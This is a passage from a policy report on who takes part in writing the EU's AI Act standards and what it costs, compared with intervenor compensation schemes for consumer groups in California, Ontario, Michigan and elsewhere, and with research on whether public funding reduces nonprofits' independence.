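Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how the consultants were classified. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, people outside corporations and consultancies make up 45 percent. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the figure would be 62 percent. Some consultants are independent, while others have a client who pays for their time, and they don't have to disclose publicly which is the case. The questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public can't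 check how people described themselves or how many answered.

The standards bodies' reply to the Ombudsman addressed openness more than balance. They pointed to the public enquiry, a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, and said these efforts went beyond what was customary. The Commission argued that industry has the necessary expertise and is the main user of the standards. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that makes AI systems. That is a fair argument against banning companies, but the Commission could still ask for a public list of participants and who they work for.

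In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still considered access to minutes and the list of participants unresolved. In her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She thought the Commission reviewed the standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made non-binding suggestions.

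### What does it cost to take part?

National standards bodies charge membership fees, some of which are high for a small organisation but negligible for a multinational. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. The committee's 13th full meeting, in Copenhagen in November 2025, lasted four days and had about 200 registered participants.

Staff time is probably the largest cost. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards for ETUC, the trade union confederation, said that attending meetings and gathering her members' feedback is "a full-time job". In late 2025 the risk management draft alone had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Just reading and judging them, at ten minutes each, would take about 67 hours.

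Newcomers also have to learn the procedure. An expert from one non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, then sat across from people with twenty years of experience. A group that wants to hire someone that experienced faces competition. The Commission blames much of the delay in AI standards on a shortage of technical expertise.

The finished documents usually cost money as well. One online catalogue sells EN 18286, the quality management standard, as a download. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must release standards once it has cited them, so since October 2026 a group should be able to request EN 18286 without buying it. But the text is already final when the Commission cites it, and the Commission still refuses to release working documents, saying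 that this would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

### The bodies the EU already pays

Participation funding has existed here for more than a decade. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, lets the Commission finance organisations that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. The Commission gave the Ombudsman these averages:

| Body | Speaks for | Average EU grant per year | Part in AI standards |
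|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all the working groups |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness and comments on drafts |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on quality and risk management |

The grants total €4.2 million a year and cover standards of every kind, so AI gets only part of the money. The largest grant goes to SBS, which represents businesses, and the three other bodies share about €2.6 million. Small firms need help against much larger competitors, but a small company that sells hiring software may want the same loose test as a large one.

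An official evaluation from June 2025 found that EU funding mostly covers these bodies' costs. Those costs include only the work the bodies actually did, so they leave out any experts a body wanted but couldn't afford to hire. ANEC needed private foundation money to pay an expert on AI, which suggests that the public grant wasn't enough.

The choice of bodies also reflects the fact that standards in 2012 mainly dealt with product safety. None of the four exists to represent people who face discrimination because of their race or disability. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, take part in JTC 21 outside this scheme. The Commission has paid for some separate projects to help civil society and small firms participate, but these end after a few years, and the standards need regular revision.

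### Did the money change any text?

ETUC and SBS proposed the inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023 and later ran the questionnaire on membership. ETUC also has its own group of AI specialists. They met on 13 June 2025 to review the quality management and risk management drafts, then sent JTC 21 joint comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Many others also commented, and the working group dealt with the comments in closed meetings.

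The best-documented change concerns the quality management standard. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committees described a "big push" from large American companies to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, whereas the Act is about whether a product is safe. It also defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own lost profit.

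Experts in JTC 21 objected, and the dispute delayed the work by more than a year. They finally agreed to write a European standard, EN 18286, by going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted the Act. The Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable. If the text of EN 18286 keeps to the Act's definition of risk, companies that follow it can't weigh their profits against other people's rights.

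This change is important, but the public record doesn't show that any of the funded bodies caused it. SBS convened the working group and ETUC commented on a later draft, so either may have helped. The Commission's legal objection might have been enough on its own. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference, which is plausible, but they have an interest in thinking so. Because the comments are confidential, even the Commission would struggle to show taxpayers which sentences their €4.2 million had improved. If JTC 21 published each comment with its author and the working group's answer, anyone could check which comments had changed the text.

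The EU also helps with the shortage of expertise by supporting individual experts, such as the StandICT fellow who is convenor for EN 18286. The French standards body AFNOR is using other EU money to prepare training for current and future members of JTC 21, which should help newcomers most.

### How far along are the standards?

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and they missed that too. As of early December 2026, EN 18286 appears to be the only AI standard cited in the Official Journal. Most of the other documents on Portail Qualité's July list of major publications are technical reports, which explain a subject but don't give companies a presumption of compliance.

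Two important drafts from CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for public enquiry in May 2026. The first part of the framework deals with the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, and JTC 21 had planned to send that part out in January. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, has also reached the enquiry stage, after the Commission found so many problems with an earlier version that the drafters had to rewrite it.

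The standards on datasets and bias, which matter most for discrimination, were further behind. In December 2025 JTC 21 had not finished working drafts of either and was asking for more contributions on datasets.

EN 18286 took eleven and a half months from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the May drafts in spring 2027, some months before the first high-risk duties begin in December. One advantage of the delay is that civil society groups still have time to influence the text on bias. They may need to comment before the enquiry, though, as long as later comments can be left for the next version under the fast track, which CEN-CENELEC call "exceptional and temporary".

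### Should a technical committee decide questions about rights?

Some people in the committees think these questions should never have come to the committees at all. Giorgi asked how anyone could translate human rights into technical standards, and she objects to handing decisions about those rights to private organisations. Shrishak believes industry's most important victory was persuading lawmakers to treat a social issue as a technical one. He pointed out that a company could follow every step for finding bias in its data and the system might still do harm.

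If they are right, paying for seats could make matters worse. A civil society group would lose most of the arguments, and officials could then cite its presence as proof of a fair process. There is already some evidence of this. When the Ombudsman asked about inclusiveness, the Commission listed the funded bodies and the posts they hold. She noted the Commission's efforts to increase civil society participation, without anyone having to show that the groups had changed anything.

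One answer is for elected lawmakers to decide questions of value and for committees to decide technical ones. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, takes roughly this position. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it calls for properly funded participation by unions and civil society, and insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. This division is easy to apply to working hours, because a standard can leave them out.

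Technical questions are much harder to separate from questions of value when a standard deals with bias. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified men and 15 percent of qualified women. Whether that gap of five percentage points is acceptable is a question of value. How many people a company should test is partly a question of value too, because it depends on how small a gap the test should be able to detect. By the usual conventions (an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), the company would need about 700 qualified applicants of each sex to detect this gap, and about 2,500 to detect one half as large. A committee that settles on 700 to save companies money is also accepting that tests will miss many of the smaller gaps.

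The critics are right that committees make value judgements, but parliaments can't make them all. Lawmakers could set the largest acceptable gap for the most sensitive uses. They can't vote on every sample size, so someone who cares about the smaller gap should be there when the committee picks one. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards prove inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Commission officials answer to the public more directly than a private committee does, but they would need the same scarce experts, and companies would lobby them too.

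If civil society groups boycotted the committee, the standard would still take effect. Companies would get the same legal benefit from following it, and the text would probably be worse. A boycott makes sense mainly if it is public enough to persuade Parliament or a government to object. A group inside the committee could also persuade them, and with better evidence, but the confidentiality rules limit what it can say about the arguments it lost. A paid seat is most likely to lend a bad standard undeserved legitimacy when the person who holds it can't explain in public what went wrong.

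## How has paid participation worked in other regulated fields?

The EU pays groups to work on AI standards, but outsiders can't tell which sentences in the standards changed as a result. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides what privately owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies may charge, makes groups show what they contributed before it pays them. Its hearings resemble trials, with sworn witnesses and cross-examination. A consumer group that joins a case as an "intervenor" can afterwards recover the cost of its lawyers and experts if its work helped the CPUC reach a decision. The CPUC began this system, called intervenor compensation, in 1981.

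### How does a group get paid in California?

A group that intends to claim compensation must give notice within 30 days after the prehearing conference, where a judge settles the issues and the timetable, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program* page. The notice describes what the group plans to do and what it expects to spend. The judge may warn that the plan overlaps with someone else's or that the group expects too much money. Under California's *Public Utilities Code section 1804*, the group isn't guaranteed payment even if the judge doesn't object.

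Applicants must also show "significant financial hardship". An individual has to disclose personal finances, but an organisation only has to show that each member has little at stake compared with the cost of the case. Olson gives the same reason for why large groups don't organise. Almost any consumer group can pass this test. In 2010, for example, one group expected to spend about $150,000 on a case, far more than an average household's utility bill. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013), the most thorough review of the scheme, quotes a former official who said that the CPUC had made the test easy to pass to encourage groups to take part.

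Once the CPUC has decided the case, the group has 60 days to claim payment. It must prove a "substantial contribution" by citing the pages where it made an argument and the pages of the decision where the CPUC used it. A group can be paid even if it loses, as in one case where the CPUC rejected a group's argument but paid for the work because it had added a useful point of view. But in 1998 the CPUC refused to treat good faith as sufficient grounds for payment, because that would have made the test "meaningless".

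By law the CPUC should rule on the claim within 75 days. The utility in the case pays the award, then recovers the money from its customers by raising its prices. If a case concerns a whole industry, the CPUC pays from a fee that utilities collect from customers across the state.

### A worked claim

A group opposing an electricity company's request for higher prices might use a lawyer, a policy analyst and an outside consultant. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) gives median hourly rates for 2025 of about $578 for a lawyer with 12 years' experience and $272 for a policy analyst with three, and approves $750 for a senior consultant. Groups get half the normal rate for time spent preparing their compensation claims.

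| Work | Hours claimed | Hours accepted | Hourly rate | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 100 | 80 | $580 | $46,400 |
| Policy analyst | 120 | 85 | $270 | $22,950 |
| Outside consultant | 40 | 40 | $750 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer, preparing the claim | 10 | 10 | $290 | $2,900 |
| Total | 270 | 215 | | $102,250 |

The group claimed $123,300, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) cuts that by $21,050, or 17 percent. Most of the cut is for duplication, because the lawyer spent 20 hours and the analyst 30 repeating an argument that the state's consumer advocate had already made with the same evidence. The CPUC also deducts five hours the analyst spent on clerical work, which it never pays for. The group bears the loss because it has already paid its staff. If the analyst had tested the shared argument with new data, the CPUC might have accepted all 50 hours, since the law allows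 payment for work that adds to another party's case. Split among five million customers, the award would cost each about 2 cents.

These rates come from a decision on a claim by The Utility Reform Network (TURN), California's main consumer group for utilities. Pacific Gas and Electric wanted to raise its spending limits for connecting new customers by more than $3 billion over 2025 and 2026. TURN argued that the 2026 forecast included thousands of projects that the company couldn't finish that year. The CPUC agreed and removed 4,660 of them, worth about $510 million. It rejected TURN's argument that the company hadn't produced enough new evidence to justify any increase, but paid for that work too. TURN received the full $289,380 it claimed, which covered almost 490 hours of work on the case plus the time it spent on the claim.

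One of TURN's experts had worked at the CPUC for 22 years, much of that time as a judge, so the scheme helped a consumer group hire the kind of former official that companies often employ. The award also appears to contain a small mistake. The CPUC's explanation sets one lawyer's 2025 rate at $795 an hour, but its table uses $805, which adds about $700 to the total.

### Who gets the money, and when?

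From 2008 to 2012, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) awarded $25.5 million on 337 claims, or about $5.1 million a year. It reduced four claims in five, but the groups got 84 percent of what they asked for. In a sample of 20 awards, the California State Auditor found that the largest reductions were for hourly rates that were too high and work that had taken too long. In one case, a group claimed 7.6 hours for reading documents, and the CPUC paid for four because similar groups had needed less time.

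Ten groups received 84 percent of the money, and TURN alone received half. Together, the top ten usually got between $3.1 million and $3.6 million a year. In 2009 they got $7.8 million, partly because a three-year dispute over a power line near San Diego had ended. Three groups shared more than $2.2 million for that case. One was a residents' association that had formed to fight the line and never claimed again, so the scheme sometimes pays newcomers.

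Newcomers need someone to cover their costs before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) pays any award. One group had taken out loans that it had to repay from its award. A lawyer for one community group worked without pay, knowing that the CPUC might award little or nothing.

Delays make this worse. The auditor found that the CPUC had met the 75-day deadline for only 6 percent of claims, and had missed it by more than six months for 30 percent. The CPUC was also careless about the interest it owes on late awards, paying $22,100 on one award of $318,000 when it owed about $560. It had no formal procedure for checking qualifications, and the former head of one group had claimed for his work as a lawyer although he wasn't an active member of the California bar.

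Some of these problems eased. California State Auditor's *Report 2012-118 All Recommendation Responses* records that the CPUC began checking CVs and bar membership, and asked nine groups to return $41,903 in interest. By January 2014, six of them had repaid $15,334. The CPUC also commissioned a proper study of market pay, but didn't apply the new rates until 2021. In the first nine months of 2016, it decided 55 percent of claims on time.

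But the delays came back. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026), a 3 August list of undecided claims, includes one for $403,164 that the Green Power Institute had filed more than 19 months earlier. TURN waited 195 days for its $289,380. The CPUC blames staff shortages, and said in 2014 that a claim takes about 40 hours to process. If that is still true, claims spend nearly all of that time waiting in a queue, and a few more staff would help smaller groups more than higher hourly rates would.

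### Do customers get their money's worth?

Decisions by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) suggest that the groups it pays to participate can save customers money. It credited one group with saving customers an estimated $354 million in a single case and paid the group $784,000 for its work. But such estimates depend on what would have happened without the group, and the regulator's staff might have spotted the same problem the group did.

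California's separate scheme for insurance allows a rough estimate of a consumer group's effect on prices, because the regulator's staff and the group each propose a lower increase than the insurer requests. Consumer Watchdog (2026), which earns most of the fees under this scheme, lists the figures for its cases. In one, State Farm asked to raise car insurance prices by 23.4 percent. The staff proposed 21.49 percent, Consumer Watchdog proposed 17.65 percent, and the regulator approved 17.7 percent. Consumer Watchdog puts the saving at $326 million, which counts the whole difference between the requested and approved increases. If the regulator would otherwise have approved its staff's figure, the group can take credit for about two-thirds of that, or $217 million.

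The same adjustment makes a much bigger difference in a case about Liberty's home insurance. Liberty asked for a 29.1 percent rate increase, the staff figure was 18.5 percent and the regulator approved 16.5 percent. The adjustment cuts the claimed saving from $31.1 million to about $4.9 million, which is still over 170 times the group's fee of $28,440.

Even these lower estimates may be too high. An insurer that expects a cut may ask for more than it needs, and staff who know that a consumer group will push for a lower figure may leave some of that work to the group. In two other cases on the list, the staff figure was higher than the company's own request, so it is a doubtful guide to what the regulator would have approved. Still, the fees are so small compared with the sums in dispute that a group would only need to make a difference occasionally to justify them.

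### The Federal Trade Commission's programme

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair business practices. In 1975 Congress let it pay people to take part when it wrote new rules for an industry. Applicants had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard and that the FTC needed to hear to decide fairly. They also had to be unable to afford the costs themselves. Other federal agencies soon had similar powers. *Review of Programs for Reimbursement for Public Participation in Federal Rulemaking Proceedings* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, names three of them, including the Environmental Protection Agency.

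*Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, by the law professor Barry Boyer, evaluates the FTC's programme up to January 1979. The FTC hadn't asked for the power to pay participants and had no obvious office to run the programme. It chose the Bureau of Consumer Protection, whose lawyers also drafted the rules and argued for them at the hearings. A committee advised on applications and the bureau's director approved them. The officials who wanted a rule could therefore decide which outsiders got money to comment on it.

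Critics soon accused the FTC of funding its allies. *Kept Critics* (1981), an article attacking the programme in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports testimony to Congress that supporters of more regulation received 95 percent of the money between November 1978 and May 1979. A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund". When senators complained that all seven groups funded in a case about advertising to children wanted a rule, FTC officials replied that the groups disagreed about what the rule should be.

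The 95 percent figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because Congress had told the FTC to fund people who couldn't afford to take part, and most opponents of a new rule were companies that could. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, added that companies could deduct their costs from taxable income. At the 46 percent corporate tax rate of the time, a profitable company that spent $100,000 on lawyers paid up to $46,000 less tax. Testing for favouritism would require comparing the FTC's approval rates for a rule's supporters and opponents who had equally little money. Still, the FTC had made the accusation easy to believe by putting the bureau in charge.

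Boyer found that paid participants did their work as competently as unpaid ones. He could not tell whether they had changed the rules, because he had no objective way to measure one participant's influence. He also thought the FTC could never have satisfied everyone, because Congress hadn't said whether it wanted expert evidence or a wider range of ordinary participants, and these aims lead to different choices about whom to fund. An economist who has appeared at ten hearings will probably give better evidence on prices than a first-time witness from a tenants' association, but the tenants may not feel that the economist represents them.

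*Public Participation in Rulemaking by the Federal Trade Commission* (1981) reports that the vast majority of 46 funding recipients surveyed said they could not have taken part without the money. Recipients have an obvious reason to say this, but the hardship test makes it plausible.

The FTC's public participation programme was controversial but small. According to GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979), Congress authorised $500,000 for each of the first three years and $750,000 for 1979, and the FTC expected to use no more than half of the 1979 sum. In 1980 Congress capped payments at $75,000 per participant for any one rule and reserved a quarter of the money for small businesses. The programme gradually ended in the early 1980s, and Congress repealed the FTC's power to fund participants in 1994.

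### Paying before the decision

Ontario's Intervenor Funding Project Act of 1988 let groups get money before a hearing on energy or the environment. Board members who would not hear the case decided which groups got funding, and the company or public body behind the proposal had to pay. A group had to show that it lacked the money, had tried to raise some elsewhere, had tried to team up with others who shared its interest, and had a clear plan for spending the award.

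The largest test was Ontario Hydro's 25-year plan for the province's electricity supply. Groups received more than C$20 million to examine the plan, but the utility withdrew it in 1993, before the hearing produced a decision. Demand for electricity had turned out much lower than forecast, which was probably enough reason to withdraw the plan, so nobody can say how much the groups contributed to that outcome. The province let the Act expire in 1996. Ontario's energy regulator still orders companies to pay groups' costs, but generally after the groups have done the work.

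California has also had trouble with abandoned cases. After a merger involving AT&T fell through, the CPUC closed its review but paid two groups for their work on it. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, AT&T's affiliates argued that the groups couldn't have contributed to a decision on the merger because the CPUC never made one. If a scheme pays only for influence on a final decision, groups must cover their own costs whenever a company withdraws, even if it does so because of their evidence.

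Since 1982, Michigan has used a compromise between funding groups in advance and reimbursing them afterwards. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono et al., 2026) describes an independent five-member board that awards grants before the work begins. Board members cannot have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups that apply. Groups submit receipts as they spend the money and receive up to 85 percent of their grant this way, and the rest once the board approves a final report. In 2024 the board gave about $2.1 million to five organisations for work on 15 cases, an average of $142,000 per case.

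*Powering Participation* comes from the Environmental Defense Fund and Gridworks, a non-profit that works on electricity policy. The Environmental Defense Fund has an interest in the subject, since CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025) lists a claim the Fund had filed nearly 18 months earlier. But the study does report failures. Colorado has had a law on intervenor compensation since 1996 and has never paid anyone. Alaska has received three requests since 1980 and rejected them all. Idaho allows a total of $40,000 per case for all groups, which would pay for 69 hours of work by the lawyer in the worked example.

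The study found 13 American states with active schemes, only three of which pay solely after the decision. Illinois used to pay only groups that had won on at least one issue, but it dropped that condition in 2025 and now allows some payment in advance.

### A fund and a permanent consumer body

Canada's Broadcasting Participation Fund began in 2012 with C$3 million that the broadcasting regulator required the telecoms company Bell to pay when it bought the television network CTV. An independent board uses the fund to reimburse groups that represent the public in broadcasting cases, so neither the regulator nor the broadcasters make the decision. But a fund that depends on payments from mergers can run out of money when there are no mergers. A 2023 law lets the regulator require broadcasters and streaming services to contribute to the cost of public participation.

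Australia pays for an organisation instead of individual cases. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) has represented telephone and internet users since 2009. The government gives it more than A$2 million a year and recovers the money through a charge on telecoms companies. ACCAN can therefore keep permanent staff, respond to consultations at short notice and work on industry codes that never lead to a formal decision. It also gives small research grants to others.

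The disadvantage is that ACCAN doesn't have to prove, case by case, that its work made a difference. It also has to speak for people who want different things. A rural customer may want companies to spend more on remote coverage, while a city customer may prefer a lower bill.

### The state-paid advocate

Most American states have gone further and set up a public office whose lawyers and economists argue for customers before the utility regulator. California's office had 137 posts in 2012 and took part in 176 cases that year, according to the California State Auditor. It is part of the CPUC, the state's utility regulator, but the governor appoints its director. Its legal goal is the lowest price consistent with safe and reliable service. This leaves other groups to represent other interests, such as disability organisations that want a phone subsidy to work for people who can't use an ordinary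 phone.

*The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (2014), by Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, compared regulators' decisions on electricity companies in states with and without a consumer advocate. It found that regulators in states with an advocate were less generous to the companies, including in how much profit they allowed.

Even a small cut in allowed profit can save customers a lot of money. A regulator typically sets prices so that shareholders can earn a certain percentage on the money they have invested. If they have invested $20 billion across a state, lowering that percentage by a tenth of a point saves customers about $20 million a year, enough to pay for about 130 staff at $150,000 each.

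States choose whether to have an advocate, which makes the office's effect on prices hard to isolate. Holburn and Richard Vanden Bergh showed in 2006 that politics helped determine which states created one. Voters angry about electricity bills may persuade politicians both to create the office and to appoint tougher regulators, in which case prices might have fallen without the office. Comparing each state with itself before and after it created an advocate would account for lasting differences between states, such as a stronger consumer movement, but not for timing. Many states created their advocates in the 1970s and early 1980s, when energy prices had risen sharply and regulators were under pressure anyway.

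This is still better evidence than a group's own list of the savings it says it achieved, because it includes cases where nobody paid for an advocate. But the advocates it covers were public offices with permanent staff, and a small charity with a grant for one hearing may achieve much less.

### How do the schemes compare?

| Scheme | When groups get the money | Who decides | Known sums |
|---|---|---|---|
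| California's CPUC | After the decision | The regulator | About $5.1 million a year, 2008–2012 |
| Federal Trade Commission | For each rule, on application | The regulator | Nearly $2 million in total by 1981 |
| Ontario, until 1996 | Before the hearing | Board members not hearing the case | More than C$20 million for one plan |
| Michigan | As they spend it | An independent board | About $2.1 million a year in grants |
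| Canada's Broadcasting Participation Fund | After the work | An independent board | C$3 million to start |
| Australia's ACCAN | Every year | The government | More than A$2 million a year |

Payment after the decision protects customers from paying for useless work, but it moves the risk to the group. If a small charity borrows $100,000 at 8 percent and waits 20 months for its award, it owes about $13,300 in interest. The California Public Utilities Commission pays interest from the 75th day, but at the much lower rate at which large, safe companies borrow. A group with other income can absorb the difference. Advance grants do more for poor groups, but they occasionally pay for work that comes to nothing, as happened on a large scale in Ontario.

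In almost every scheme, most of the money goes to a few organisations. In California's insurance scheme, Consumer Watchdog received 97 percent of the fees in 2025 (Araullo, *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*). TURN received half of the CPUC's awards. The California Public Utilities Code says that the CPUC's scheme should encourage participation by "all groups that have a stake" in regulation, and its record on that is mixed.

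Concentrating funding in a few groups builds expertise, but it can leave others out. Consumer groups face the same companies repeatedly, and a group that has read ten of a utility's forecasts will find the weak point in the eleventh faster than a newcomer. One person interviewed for *Powering Participation* valued outside groups but found that those who didn't know the process slowed it down. The same study reports that only Washington state has paid a Native American tribe to participate, although utilities often build on or near tribal land. A funder that wants both experienced and new participants will probably have to pay for training as well as participation in hearings.

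Who awards the money seems to matter more than the size of the budget. Wisconsin's utility commissioners make the awards themselves, and advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that environmental groups' chances had varied with the commissioners' politics. The FTC lost its programme over a similar suspicion. Michigan spends about as much each year as the FTC did over the life of its programme, and its independent board has survived for more than 40 years. One board's survival isn't proof, but it suggests that regulators shouldn't choose who is paid to criticise their rules.

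### What carries over to AI?

California's test works because a utility case has named parties, a public record and a written decision that answers their arguments. TURN could point to a page of its brief and to the page where the CPUC removed 4,660 projects. A group that wanted to claim payment for its work on the EU's code of practice for AI models could show that a sentence changed between two drafts, but the drafters didn't have to say whose comment had persuaded them. Work on AI standards has the same problem, and members of parliament can vote for an amendment without giving a reason.

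Utility cases also produce savings that can be measured in dollars. A cut in electricity prices is easier to compare with a group's fee than a hiring system being tested for smaller differences in how it treats men and women, though getting that testing done is an achievement too. If funders paid only for measurable savings, groups would have a reason to work on prices and neglect rights.

AI rules change too quickly for groups to be paid on the CPUC's timetable. The 2026 changes to the AI Act went from proposal to law in about eight months. A group that waited as long for its expenses as the Green Power Institute did would have had to take part in the whole process without the money.

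Deciding who should pay is also harder in AI regulation. A utility regulator can add the award to the bills of customers who can't easily leave, but an AI rule may apply to hundreds of companies, and no regulator sets their prices.

The routine parts of these schemes would transfer with little change. Any funder could publish hourly rates, ask for timesheets, refuse to pay twice for the same argument and list every award. The hardship test would also work, because months of technical committee work cost far more than a person rejected by a hiring system has at stake.

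The closest match to a utility case would be a formal decision about a single company, such as whether an AI developer has broken the law and what it must change. A group could submit evidence, the authority could answer it in writing, and a third party could judge whether the evidence had helped. Some disputes about AI already go before utility regulators, who decide how much other customers must pay towards new power lines and power stations for data centres. In states with an active scheme that covers such cases, consumer groups can apply for money to argue them.

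## Does public money make civil society groups less independent?

The US Federal Trade Commission lost its participation programme after critics accused officials of funding their allies. Any government that pays groups to influence its rules invites the same suspicion. A group that depends on a ministry for money may hold back from criticising it, and the ministry may prefer to fund groups that already agree with it.

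### The critics' case

The best-known version of this argument is in *Sock Puppets* (Snowdon, 2012), a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. A sock puppet is a false online identity that someone uses to praise their own opinions. Snowdon argued that British governments did something similar by funding charities that lobbied for what ministers and officials already wanted.

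He assumed that officials, like businesspeople, look after their own interests, which a bigger budget usually serves. They don't need to pay anyone to demand popular policies, so he expected them to fund campaigns for unpopular ones, such as higher taxes and new agencies. Funded groups would exaggerate their causes to win the next grant. They would speak up when they agreed with their funder but keep quiet when they disagreed, while unfunded groups struggled to be heard. In AI policy, a regulator that wanted more staff could fund groups that call for tougher enforcement, then cite the groups' letters as evidence of public demand.

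Snowdon reported that 27,000 British charities, about 16 percent of the total, got more than three-quarters of their income from the state. Many of these charities provide services under contract, so the figure does not show how many lobbied.

Critics also object that taxpayers have to support views they reject. Someone who thinks the AI Act will drive companies out of Europe still helps pay for groups that defend it, and can't stop paying as a donor could. A good reply is that taxpayers also fund legal aid for people they may dislike, because courts decide better after hearing both sides. But the comparison works only if the funder supports interests that would otherwise go unrepresented, whatever position they take. An association of small firms that finds the AI Act too strict should have the same chance of a grant as a group that finds it too weak.

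Civil society groups are unelected, and Snowdon complained that most state-funded ones campaign for causes without wide support. Participation funding exists partly to support such causes, because popular ones can raise their own money. Disabled people are a minority, for example, and a campaign for accessible hiring software will never attract as many donors as one for a children's hospital. The campaign can be right that the software misjudges people with speech impairments, however few members it has. Size and internal democracy matter more when a group tells officials what "the public" wants, and officials should then ask for its evidence.

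### What do groups do once they have the money?

*Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) uses two American samples to test whether public money keeps groups out of politics. In the first, leaders of 1,236 religious congregations answered questions in 1998 about eight kinds of political activity, such as lobbying, registering voters and organising marches. Among congregations that got government money for social services, 59 percent had done at least one, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

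Outgoing congregations may be more likely both to seek grants and to enter politics, so the sociologists adjusted for size, religious tradition and community involvement. Funded congregations were still more active on all eight measures, and the difference was statistically significant on four. But only 3 percent of congregations received such money, so the comparison rests on a small group.

The second sample began with 229 non-profits in Minneapolis and St Paul. The researchers followed them from 1980 to 1994, so they could check whether funding in one period predicted lobbying in the next. Forty percent of the groups with public money in 1992 lobbied over the following two years, compared with 17 percent of those without. After adjustments, public money had a positive effect on lobbying in three of twelve estimates and no clear effect in the other nine.

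Other American studies have mostly found similar results. *Fear the Government?* (2016) combines 218 estimates from 38 studies and finds a slight positive link between government funding and advocacy. Independent Sector's *Unlocking the impact of funding on nonprofit advocacy* reports that groups with government or foundation grants are more likely to campaign on issues.

These results are good evidence that public money doesn't generally silence groups, but they are a poor test of Snowdon's argument. He expected funded groups to be vocal whenever they agreed with the government, and Chaves and colleagues didn't know what the groups had lobbied for. They also left out organisations whose main purpose is advocacy, the kind that participation funding would mostly support.

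European evidence is more mixed. Among groups in the EU's lobbying register, those that relied more on public money spent a smaller share of their budgets on lobbying. Holding other characteristics equal, the predicted share was 36 percent for a group with no public money and 27 percent for a group funded entirely by public money. Money from national governments had this effect, but EU money made no measurable difference. However, a group that a ministry pays to run training courses will spend a smaller share of its larger budget on lobbying even if it criticises the ministry as often as before.

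*Between Decorporatization and Contract-Based Governance* (2026) compares surveys of Norwegian voluntary organisations from 1983 and 2013. The amount of public money a group received was more strongly linked to its contact with the authorities in 2013 than in 1983. Among groups without seats on official committees, those with public funding also tended to be more active in parliament and government. Only 27.5 percent of organisations answered the 2013 survey, down from 68.4 percent in 1983, so the comparison is rough.

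Groups can have contact with officials without criticising them. The Norwegian article cites Swedish research in which groups understood public funding to include a right to criticise policy, though the funding may still have discouraged open attacks. It also cites a study of Flanders, where heavily funded groups concentrated on cooperative discussions about services and did less to shape policy. Public money probably helps groups take part, but it may soften what some of them say. The kind of grant also seems to matter. In American studies, groups that receive money for their general work tend to do more advocacy, while those with narrow service contracts do the same amount or less.

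### Do grants drive away other donors?

Public money could also make a group less independent by displacing its other income. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined earlier studies in 2017 and found that, on average, an extra dollar of government support reduced private donations by 64 cents in laboratory experiments, but donations rose by 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory. One likely reason for the difference is that people in an experiment know exactly what the government has given, while most donors to a charity don't.

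The effect varies widely around that average. Tax records of more than 8,000 American charities suggest that donations fall by about 75 cents for each dollar of grant money, almost entirely because charities cut back their own fundraising after they get a grant. Suppose a group raises €400,000 a year from donors and then gets €200,000 from the state. The state would provide a third of the group's income if donations stayed the same, but 44 percent if they fell by 75 cents per euro of state funding, which would leave the group with only €50,000 more than before.

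The charities' own decisions cause most of this loss, so a funder could prevent much of it by asking groups to keep up their fundraising. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, another synthesis of the research, concludes that groups should worry more about their ability to compete for each source of funding than about a trade-off between sources.

### The dispute over the EU's environmental grants

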